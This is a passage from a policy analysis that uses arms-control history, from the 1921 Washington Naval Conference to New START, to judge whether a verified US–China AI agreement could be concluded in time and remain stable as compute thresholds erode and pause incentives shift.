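The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington Naval Conference in 1921 by offering to scrap thirty named American battleships and battlecruisers, some old and some under construction. He then listed the ships Britain and Japan should scrap in return. The other delegations had expected a ceremonial speech. Within a week Britain suspended work on its newest battlecruisers. Hughes's offer spared the conference months of argument about principles because it was specific and asked the most of the United States, the country best able to outbuild the others.

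All three governments badly wanted to save money. Naval spending took about a third of Japan's national budget. Hughes also knew how much Japan would concede, because American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic cables. Japan asked for seven tons of capital ships for every ten American tons, and accepted six in return for a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. France and Italy also joined the treaty and accepted much smaller fleets of capital ships.

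The five powers left submarines out of the treaty because France refused a low limit. They limited the size of cruisers but not the number, so navies competed to build cruisers of the maximum permitted size until a further treaty in 1930 limited cruiser building as well. Ratification took far longer than the talks, and the treaty entered into force only in August 1923, after France had ratified it. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits ended in 1936.

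### Eight days in 1991

The quickest large reduction in nuclear weapons involved no treaty. In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow made the American government worry about who would control thousands of Soviet short-range nuclear weapons, which the army had spread over several republics. President George H. W. Bush asked for ideas in early September, and on 27 September he announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles, and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same.

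Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, answered on 5 October with broadly matching cuts. The Soviet Union dissolved before the end of the year, so talks as slow as those for START I would have outlasted it. By May 1992 Russia had brought the short-range nuclear weapons back from the other former Soviet republics.

Each side could act on its own because it lost little if the other failed to follow. The United States had planned to use many of these weapons against a Soviet advance through central Europe, and Soviet forces were already leaving the region. This fits Bennett's observation that arms control does relatively well with weapons that are losing their military use. A country would take a much greater risk if it were the first to pledge to give up something it still regarded as decisive.

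The announcements were not legally binding, and they included no detailed shared list of weapons and no inspections. The United States later accused Russia of not keeping all its promises. Outside estimates still give Russia more than a thousand short-range warheads, but there is no agreed starting number to check them against. A formal treaty might have set one, if there had been time to negotiate it.

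### How governments save time

These cases, together with a few others, suggest eight ways to shorten the process:

| Method | Stage it shortens | Example | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few parties | Talks | Three in Moscow, 1963 | Others remain free to act |
| Narrow scope | Talks | No limit on underground tests | Competition moves to what is left out |
| Prepared text | Talks | Accident guidelines of 1985 | Someone must do the work beforehand |
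| Fixed end date | Talks | New START, ten years | The limit can lapse |
| Deadline and voting | Talks | Cluster munitions, 2007–08 | Major powers can stay away |
| Low ratification threshold | After signature | Three states, 1986 | Few states bound at first |
| Provisional application | After signature | Conventional forces in Europe, 1992 | States can usually stop easily |
| Matching pledges | Nearly all stages | Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | No legal duty or agreed checks |

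Narrowing the scope can help even after years of failure. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated over troops in central Europe from 1973 without reaching an agreement. In the 1980s, as Sokov describes, they agreed on a new mandate to free the talks from their accumulated disputes. The new talks opened in March 1989, focused on tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment, and covered Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals. Twenty-two states signed a treaty in November 1990. The new mandate was only part of the reason the talks succeeded, because the Soviet leader also wanted cuts and communist governments were falling across eastern Europe during the negotiations. The parties applied the treaty provisionally from July 1992, and inspections began almost four months before it entered into force.

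Syria is a more dramatic case of provisional application. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September and agreed to apply it at once, and inspectors arrived on 1 October. They could arrive that quickly because the convention's inspection agency had already existed for sixteen years. SIPRI notes that the declared stockpile is gone, but investigators were still pursuing gaps in Syria's declaration years later.

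New START shows that inspections don't always make an agreement slow to negotiate. The United States and Russia began talks in spring 2009 and in April 2010 signed the treaty, which let each country inspect the other's missile bases. START I was due to expire in December 2009, which gave them a deadline, although they missed it. More importantly, START I had given them fifteen years' experience of each other's inspectors and a text they could cut down, so they didn't have to work out how to count missiles from scratch.

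States that want a treaty can avoid being vetoed by those that don't if they negotiate on their own. In 2007 a group of governments, frustrated with consensus talks, began a separate process on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Wan and colleagues describe four changes from the earlier talks: the participants accepted the goal before they started, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes, and included civil society groups. They finished on time, and more than a hundred states eventually joined. The United States, Russia and China did not, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons since. Wan and colleagues think the treaty has still made using them more damaging to a country's reputation. That effect may be useful for a weapon many armies can do without, but the method can't restrain a major power that stays outside.

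Ratification can also be quick when the main states want it to be. The Paris climate agreement could enter into force only after 55 states that together produced 55 percent of greenhouse gas emissions had joined. Governments adopted it on 12 December 2015, and it entered into force on 4 November 2016, according to the treaty database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The United States and China had joined on the same day that September. President Obama joined without asking the Senate for approval, a step that a successor can easily undo, as President Trump's later withdrawals show.

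Other recent treaties took longer. The 2023 agreement on marine life in the high seas took 31 months to enter into force, based on dates given by the United Nations. The treaty banning nuclear weapons opened for signature in September 2017 and took effect in January 2021, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. Formal talks on that treaty took only a few months, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

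Governments sometimes avoid ratification altogether. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the 2015 Iran nuclear deal was made as a political agreement to keep it away from the US Senate. It still had detailed limits and international inspectors, so an agreement can be demanding without ratification. But it had little protection against a change of government, and the United States left it in 2018.

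### What the Biological Weapons Convention left out

In 1968 negotiators in Geneva were discussing chemical and biological weapons together. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, because armies had little experience of using them and thought them unreliable. President Nixon made this easier in November 1969 by giving up the American biological weapons programme without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union objected to the separation until March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, almost 21 years before the Chemical Weapons Convention.

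Much of the time saved came from leaving out verification. The convention bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons, and gave members nine months after entry into force to destroy what they had. It gave nobody the right to check whether they had complied. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

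The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three official custodians, violated it from the start. In the early 1970s it set up a network of ostensibly civilian institutes, known as Biopreparat, which helped turn its existing biological weapons programme into the largest the world has seen. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, smallpox and plague for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

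The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. The United States had meanwhile destroyed its own weapons, so for about twenty years the agreement restrained the United States while giving the Soviet Union cover for its programme.

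Inspections might not have prevented this. A laboratory working on a vaccine can look much like one working on a weapon, and Iraq later hid a nuclear programme from inspectors whose task was easier. The realistic alternative in 1972 may also have been no treaty. The convention did at least establish a rule that almost every state accepts, and no government today openly claims a right to biological weapons.

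But verification proved very hard to add. The convention's members began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995, when relations between Washington and Moscow were about as good as they have ever been. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would put commercial and military secrets at risk without catching a determined cheater. More than half a century after it was signed, the convention still has no inspectors. This is far from unusual, as Wan and colleagues find that nearly 40 percent of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 have no form of oversight.

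## Whether an AI agreement could be concluded in time

The timing premise fails if governments need more time to reach and apply an agreement than they have before developers build what it should prevent. As an inequality, the objection is

$$w+n+r+v>a$$

Here $w$ is the wait between a serious proposal and the first talks, $n$ is the length of the talks, $r$ is the time from signature to entry into force, and $v$ is any further time before inspections begin. The time available, $a$, runs from the serious proposal to the arrival of the dangerous capability. The answer also depends on a forecast of AI, so a record of slow treaties isn't enough to settle it.

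The AI developer Anthropic published a widely read version of the objection, *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, on 4 June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI, but they warn that earlier verification regimes, such as the one for the American-Soviet missile treaty of 1987, "took decades" to build, and add, "We don't have that long." Goldstein lists this problem first among the obstacles to AI arms control.

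The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Favaro and Clark cite, took seven years rather than decades, from the start of talks in 1980 to the signing of a treaty with inspections. Other inspected treaties took between two years (New START) and about 29 (the Chemical Weapons Convention) to get from a first proposal to inspections. But Favaro and Clark are referring to trust as well as equipment, and "decades" is a fairer description of how long trust takes to build. New START was quick partly because it continued an earlier inspection system, whereas the United States and China have no bilateral arms treaty to build on.

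Favaro and Clark think time is short because AI systems do a growing share of AI development. They also note that the length of the software tasks models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, the tasks would become 64 times longer over the two years that New START took. The trend could lead to what they call recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark predicts that such a system will more likely than not exist by the end of 2028.

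### Forecasts of different events

Forecasters disagree about how much time is left, partly because they are forecasting different events.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give one of the earliest dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They work with the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts. All of them think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that superintelligence in the usual sense, meaning AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

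Lifland and colleagues take their main evidence from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' own models had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November. They warn that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

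Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel has moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. "Superhuman AI" is a loose term that could mean an automated researcher or something that surpasses people at everything.

The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. That date could be right even if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, since a company could automate its own research long before AI had automated everything else. Most proposed treaties are also meant to prevent a different event from full automation. Erdil's estimate for something closer to that event is a chance of about 20 percent that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems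 better than any human expert before 2029.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* gives dates between these extremes. It puts the chance of AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs at 25 percent by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. Its reasons for expecting a later date include a shortage of computing power from about 2028 and the possibility that progress is harder near the top of the human range. Favaro and Clark also say that progress could stall for lack of chips or energy, which would give governments the most time, but they think this is unlikely.

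All these dates can change a lot in a year. At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project put superintelligence at 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In April 2026 the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change in August, and the large revision came in November. A government that consulted the group in January 2026 would have planned for about eight years, but by November it would have heard that there might be little more than one.

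Recent forecasting errors give some reason to take the early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Nearly everyone had underestimated progress, including "superforecasters", who have the best records on geopolitical questions. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18. But the blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, suspects that some forecasters are now overcorrecting for having been too slow, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

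### A schedule from January 2027

Suppose that in January 2027 the American or Chinese government makes a serious proposal for a limit with inspections. The table below adds up the stages at three speeds, based on past agreements. The fast column uses the stage lengths of New START. The middling column uses the median length of each stage across the eleven agreements compared earlier that took effect, except for the last stage, which uses only the five that had inspections. The slow column uses the medians of those five for every stage.

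| | Fast | Middling | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to first talks (years) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| First talks to signature | 0.9 | 2.8 | 9.1 |
| Signature to entry into force | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Entry into force to inspections | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 | 5.5 | 15.0 |
| Inspections begin | January 2029 | Mid-2032 | January 2042 |
| If a superhuman AI researcher arrives at the end of 2027 | 1 year late | 4.5 years late | 14 years late |
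| If superhuman AI arrives at the end of 2028 | About level | 3.5 years late | 13 years late |
| If full automation arrives at the start of 2040 | 11 years early | 7.5 years early | 2 years late |

If the 2027 forecast is right, all three schedules would finish too late, even the fastest. With Sentinel's date, only an agreement as quick as New START has a chance. It would be signed in January 2028, and inspections would begin at the very end of that year or just after. With a deadline of 2040, the speed of diplomacy matters only if the talks go badly.

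The choice between the middling and slow columns depends on which past treaties an AI agreement would most resemble. The middling column includes treaties such as the ban on biological weapons, which took less time because it left out inspections. The slow column deserves more weight if an AI agreement would be worthless without inspections. Adding up medians is also a rough method. It gives 15 years for the slow column, but the median total for the five treaties with inspections was 12.8 years. Using that figure would bring the slow date forward to autumn 2039, just before Erdil's date.

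Other assumptions make the table's three finishing dates too early. The table leaves out the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has still not taken effect 30 years after it opened for signature, and the unfinished talks on autonomous weapons. The dates also depend on a proposal in January 2027, which nobody has promised, since Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to discuss AI incidents but not limits. Each month the proposal is delayed makes all three dates a month later.

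Using a single date for AI also makes the answer look more definite than it is. If the median forecast is 2040, an agreement that takes effect in 2040 has only an even chance of being in time. The forecast in *My AI Opinions* has three dates, which are enough for a rough calculation. Linear interpolation between them gives the fast schedule about a two-in-three chance of beating the forecast's milestone, the middling schedule slightly more than an even chance, and the slow schedule about a one-in-three chance. On these figures, moving from the slow schedule to the fast one would roughly double the chance of being in time but still leave about a one-in-three chance of being late.

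### Plan A's calendar

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a detailed scenario with a timeline for an agreement between the American and Chinese governments. The two governments act in time to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would have arrived in 2030 if they had done nothing. The AI Futures Project describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

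Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario that its author helped write. In the late 2020s, the United States and China agree to place almost all AI chips in data centres that each side can inspect. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable systems there, under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they pause at systems about as capable as the greatest human geniuses and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Development of superintelligence resumes in about 2040.

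This schedule was already tight in July, because it put the agreement only a year or two before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. The November forecast makes it much harder to meet, because the systems at which Plan A would pause in the mid-2030s, inside guarded and monitored data centres, could now exist before 2028 without any agreement. *Introducing Plan A* says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Even if engineers started in January 2027, they would finish between January 2028 and January 2029, after the same group now expects a superhuman AI researcher to exist.

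In response, Lifland and colleagues now want a quicker step before the international agreement, an industry-wide pause or at least much slower development. Plan A's sequence could still work if governments started it earlier, or if the November forecast turns out to be too early. thezvi argues that a plan should allow for both possibilities, because one that works only if the crisis comes in 2027 is also bad.

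The political obstacles have not shrunk. Axios' *First look* lists a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China and an American administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right course to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

### Ways to gain time

The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, so governments and companies could gain time by slowing development. If all leading developers worked at half speed from January 2027, a capability due at the end of that year would arrive at the end of 2028, about when inspections would begin under an agreement that moved as quickly as New START. To allow enough time for the middling schedule, developers would have to work at less than a fifth of their normal speed for five and a half years.

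An interim halt has a nuclear precedent. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a test ban. They had no treaty or inspectors, and the halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The negotiators had still not agreed on a ban by then.

A halt to AI training would be harder to trust than a ban on nuclear tests, because a training run is much harder to detect than a large nuclear test. Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but that would require some of the same verification that makes a treaty slow to conclude. Favaro and Clark say that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company led. Racing ahead may not secure a lead either. Lifland and colleagues think that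 if an American company soon trains a superhuman AI researcher, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model.

Governments could also start with a partial agreement. In the fast schedule, the two sides sign after a year and then wait almost ten months for ratification. With an executive agreement and definitive signature, they could be bound from January 2028, although the United States might still need a new law to bind American companies. The first text could also cover only the steps that need the least new technology. Plan A begins by controlling the supply of new chips and tracing existing ones through customer records. An agreement to do only that wouldn't stop any training runs, but any later limit would depend on these first steps.

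Urgency can shorten the talks too, as it did after the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl. Plan A relies on this in its scenario, where several shocks like the appearance of Anthropic's bug-finding model Mythos convince the American government that it is losing control. Fear could greatly reduce $w$ and $n$. It would reduce $v$ less, because engineers would still have to build and test the monitoring equipment, and the quick agreements of 1963 and 1986 had no inspections. An AI shock big enough to make governments act might also come only shortly before the event they wanted to prevent, or might itself be that event.

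### Acting before the danger is agreed

Governments would have more time if they started before a shock, but many would then be negotiating over a danger they did not yet believe in. This is a case of the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. A technology is easy to control when it is new, but by the time people can tell what harm it will do, it is hard to control.

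In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes how the company faced this dilemma. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. But it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, and laws written then could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the worst risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei now considers the risks clear enough to justify compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, but he worries that governments' early steps are at least a year behind the technology.

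Amodei adds that the most powerful systems may soon need much stricter controls, closer to those on nuclear materials, but does not want to design rules for that danger yet. Waiting is a sensible way to avoid bad domestic rules, and it suits a legislature that can act quickly once there is evidence. But Amodei thinks Congress can take several years to act, and that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" may be only a year or two away. An international agreement would probably take longer than an act of Congress. On the middle schedule, governments that waited for the danger to become obvious would have working inspections five and a half years after it did.

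Acting early also has risks. A treaty is harder to correct than a domestic law, and a badly chosen limit could use up the political support for a better one. The governments that adopted the Montreal Protocol without proof at least knew there was an ozone hole. Even people who worry about AI disagree about how close the danger is. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told The Independent that no expert really disputes that AI could be humanity's last technology if nobody learns to make it safe, but that how far away this is remains an open question. In the same article, Gary Marcus, a retired professor of neuroscience, dismissed the AI Futures Project's first scenario as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo".

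A conditional agreement could partly avoid the dilemma. Governments would now negotiate and ratify limits that would apply only after a specified event. They could complete these slow stages while still disagreeing about the danger, and a government that thought the event was decades away would give up little by signing. Favaro and Clark say that any credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. The trigger would be hard to define. One candidate is the speed of AI research inside the leading companies, which METR has now estimated at Anthropic. METR's central estimate was twice the historical rate, but it considered anything from 1.3 to three times plausible. If a treaty had set the trigger at 1.5 times, governments could not have been sure whether Anthropic had reached it.

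## Whether an agreement keeps working as the technology advances

Even if governments reach an agreement in time, it can fail later because the technology it limits keeps improving. This objection is separate from the one about slow talks, and it concerns the durability premise.

Most arms treaties limit things whose effect hardly changes. A warhead counted under the American-Soviet treaty of 1991 could still do about as much damage when the treaty expired in 2009. A compute threshold limits the computation used to train an AI model, but developers get more out of the same amount of computation every year.

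### How a compute threshold goes stale

Better training methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less computation. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of somewhere between three and 60 a year. If training a dangerous model takes $C$ operations today, the legal limit is $L$, and the requirement falls by a factor of $r$ each year, developers can train that model legally after

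$$\frac{\ln(C/L)}{\ln r}\ \text{years}$$

MIRI's draft treaty sets the limit $L$ at $10^{24}$ operations. Suppose a dangerous model would take $10^{26}$ operations today. With the lowest estimate of $r$, the number needed falls below the limit after a little over four years, and with the highest, after less than 14 months.

The range is wide partly because algorithmic progress is hard to measure. One method, used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is to find the first model that reached a certain level of capability and see how much less computation later models needed to match it. That paper's data include too few starting models of different sizes to show whether progress depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes that it does, and that developers who kept building larger models became tens of thousands of times more efficient while smaller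 developers gained far less. If that is right, a treaty that kept all training runs small would also slow algorithmic progress, and its threshold would become outdated more slowly than the trend at the frontier suggests.

Developers can also make models more capable with little or no extra training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they can let a finished model compute for longer on each question, reuse an existing model to produce a cheaper one, or adjust a model for a new task, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation. The paper also quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Governments could regulate the running of models as well as their training, but *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a rule that identified powerful models by how much computation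 they used would become outdated in the same way.

The problem is worse outside monitored data centres. MIRI's draft leaves groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored, because 16 chips would need about two years to carry out $10^{24}$ operations. If the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold a year, then in two years the same chips could match a model that takes $10^{24}$ operations today in under three months. To keep that training time at two years, governments would have to lower the limit to about five chips after one year and about two after the second, and during the third year even one chip would exceed it.

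### Research limits and revisable thresholds

MIRI knew that the threshold in its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would become outdated. It set the threshold low to leave a margin, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded it. Under the draft, developers could add at most $10^{23}$ operations of training to a model that existed before the agreement. Training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need the approval of American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list.

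A margin gives only temporary protection, so the draft also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across scattered data centres, more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them. A technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. A steady threefold improvement each year would give some warning, but sudden jumps are also possible. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress. Barnett, who helped write the draft, thinks governments would probably need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months.

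The draft's main precedent for this is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out. The precedent is limited because the act kept knowledge from spreading while government laboratories went on improving the bomb. The draft would have to stop the improvement, in a field where researchers have published much of their work and most have private employers.

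Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council, at first just the United States and China, approved it. This is much faster than the Montreal Protocol's adjustment process, but either country could veto a change, whereas the Montreal parties could outvote a reluctant member.

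A veto is a bigger problem in a treaty that limits compute than in most treaties. If a limit's effect stays the same over time, a deadlock leaves the restrictions unchanged. But a fixed compute threshold gets looser as algorithms improve, because the same amount of compute can train more capable AI. A government that wants more capable AI can therefore get it just by vetoing the next reduction.

Research limits also assume that people do the research. Barnett warns that the limits would be far less effective once AI systems could do it. The draft lets people keep using existing models, on the grounds that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the path to superintelligence much. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress now makes that doubtful. Governments that adopted the draft today would probably have to check what models were doing as well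 as which ones companies were training. This is a much larger task, since a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. The version published in July 2026 acknowledges that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that even if an agreement stops two rival countries from developing more capable AI, the pause becomes harder to keep every month. Gan, an economist, starts from the danger of a breakout, in which one country secretly advances while the other keeps to the agreement. Catch-up time is how long a lagging country that breaks out would need to match a leader that has halted.

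The follower closes the gap $G$ in two ways. Its own research contributes a fixed amount $a$ each month. Diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods, closes a fixed share $d$ of whatever gap remains. The gap therefore shrinks at a rate of $a+dG$, and it reaches zero after

$$T^*=\frac{1}{d}\ln\left(1+\frac{d\,G}{a}\right)$$

For example, say the follower is 100 points behind, gains 3.4 points a month from its own research, and closes 13.3 percent of the remaining gap each month through diffusion. At first it gains nearly 17 points a month, which would close the gap in six months. But diffusion slows as there is less left to copy, and the last stretch depends on the follower's own slow research, so catching up takes about 12 months.

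Gan chose $a$ and $d$ to fit the AI Futures Project's suggested lead of four to eight months and catch-up time of about 12 months, so the 12 months is an input to the model rather than a finding. In the full model, the follower's own research also accelerates, and diffusion has to supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress to match these figures.

Next, Gan assumes that compute keeps growing during the pause, since companies would still want more chips to serve their customers. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A breakout one year into the pause starts with the same models and the same gap, but with four times the compute. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. Inspectors who take ten months to notice a breakout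 would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

Catch-up time matters because it determines the response window, which is how long the other country has to detect a breakout and respond effectively. If restarting takes no time, the response window equals the catch-up time.

The last question is whether the two governments would pay for enough monitoring. Gan assigns each government a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each government therefore does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

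Now suppose that monitoring detects a breakout at an average rate of $m$ findings a month. The chance of missing it throughout a window of $w$ months is $e^{-mw}$. If monitoring does catch it, the rival restarts and both countries are back in the race, with 1.0 each. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$e^{-mw}(3.2-1.0)\le 2.5-1.0, \quad\text{or}\quad mw\ge\ln\frac{2.2}{1.5}=0.383$$

This 0.383 measures the temptation to cheat. Each government gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, and monitoring costs it $27m$, so it will pay for at most $1.5/27=0.0556$ findings a month. Dividing the temptation by the affordable monitoring gives the shortest workable window:

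$$\frac{0.383}{0.0556}=6.89\ \text{months}$$

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Value of pausing, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, more monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost so much that both governments would rather race, which has a payoff of 1.0. Neither government has gained on the other by then, so comparing their models would show no sign of trouble. The pause in Plan A would last five years, more than three times as long as those 18.9 months.

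### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace (13% in the main example) | 8.0 |
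| Follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's pace | 2.5 |
| Follower has equal compute but is six months behind | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

At half the monitoring cost, the agreement lasts as long as it needs to. Gan assumes a 36-month pause, so a breakout begun after month 31.8 would not have time to succeed before the pause ended.

The rows on the follower's own research are the most worrying for an agreement between the United States and China. Diffusion fades as a follower catches up, but the follower's own research doesn't, and that research grows with its compute. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would be just enough for such an agreement to start.

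In the main example, the follower's own research equals what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce. By the same rule, a follower needs about 7 percent of the leader's compute to do research at 27 percent of the leader's pace, and about 18 percent to reach 42 percent. If China had a tenth of American compute and used it equally well, the agreement would fail between the third and eighth month. Nuclear history suggests that lagging countries negotiate more readily when they have nearly caught up, but in Gan's model an agreement is harder to keep when the follower is close behind.

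When two countries have equally capable AI, one that breaks out of the agreement pulls ahead at once because it has no gap to close. Gan then has to assume how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead equals six months of progress at full speed, no agreement can start, but if it equals 12 months, the agreement holds until month 12.4.

If inspectors check that both countries do as much safety research as the leader, a joint pause becomes less risky and therefore more valuable, which makes a breakout less attractive. Gan's simulation suggests that this would cut the risk of catastrophe by about a third over a 36-month pause, which would raise the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6 and shorten the window the agreement needs to 5.44 months. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research adds more than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

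### How much weight the dates can bear

The direction of these results is more believable than the dates. Gan says there is no evidence for how much governments value survival and strategic control, and the dates depend heavily on those values. If an unanswered breakout were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, the agreement would need a window of about 12.5 months but have only 12, so it could never start.

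How long the agreement holds depends just as much on how dangerous a race would be. In the main example, a race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan also tries the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a government that discovered its rival's breakout would rather keep waiting than race. The rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the threat of racing believable, and the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carries a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement holds for only a few days.

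Deterrence is also a low standard in this model. At the start of the pause, the required monitoring has only a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time. That makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. A government that thinks one superintelligence could kill everyone will want better odds. A 90 percent chance of detection within 12 months would require a rate of about 0.19 findings a month, roughly three and a half times the most either government would accept.

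Gan's model includes the resources that monitoring uses but not the exposure of secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. Monitoring costs 27 per unit in the model, and the agreement can't start if that figure rises above 47. Exposed secrets worth about three-quarters of the inspection budget would therefore be enough to prevent the agreement.

Some of Gan's assumptions are too pessimistic. Gan treats a follower that overtakes the paused leader as having won. But even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader stays paused for all 36 months, the leader in the model still reaches the final level of capability first, because it does research so much faster. If only the final level matters, the follower gains nothing by overtaking the leader during the pause. The model also covers only one decision at a time, whereas governments that expected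 to renew an agreement repeatedly would have more reason to keep it.

### What a cap on chips would change

Gan's proof that the time to catch up runs out depends on compute growing during the pause. If both countries instead froze their stock of chips on the first day, and Gan's other numbers stayed the same, the equations would give a catch-up time of about 15 months whenever a breakout began, because a late breakout would have no more chips than an early one. Even if compute still grew, but doubled every year instead of every six months, the catch-up time would stay long enough throughout the 36-month pause.

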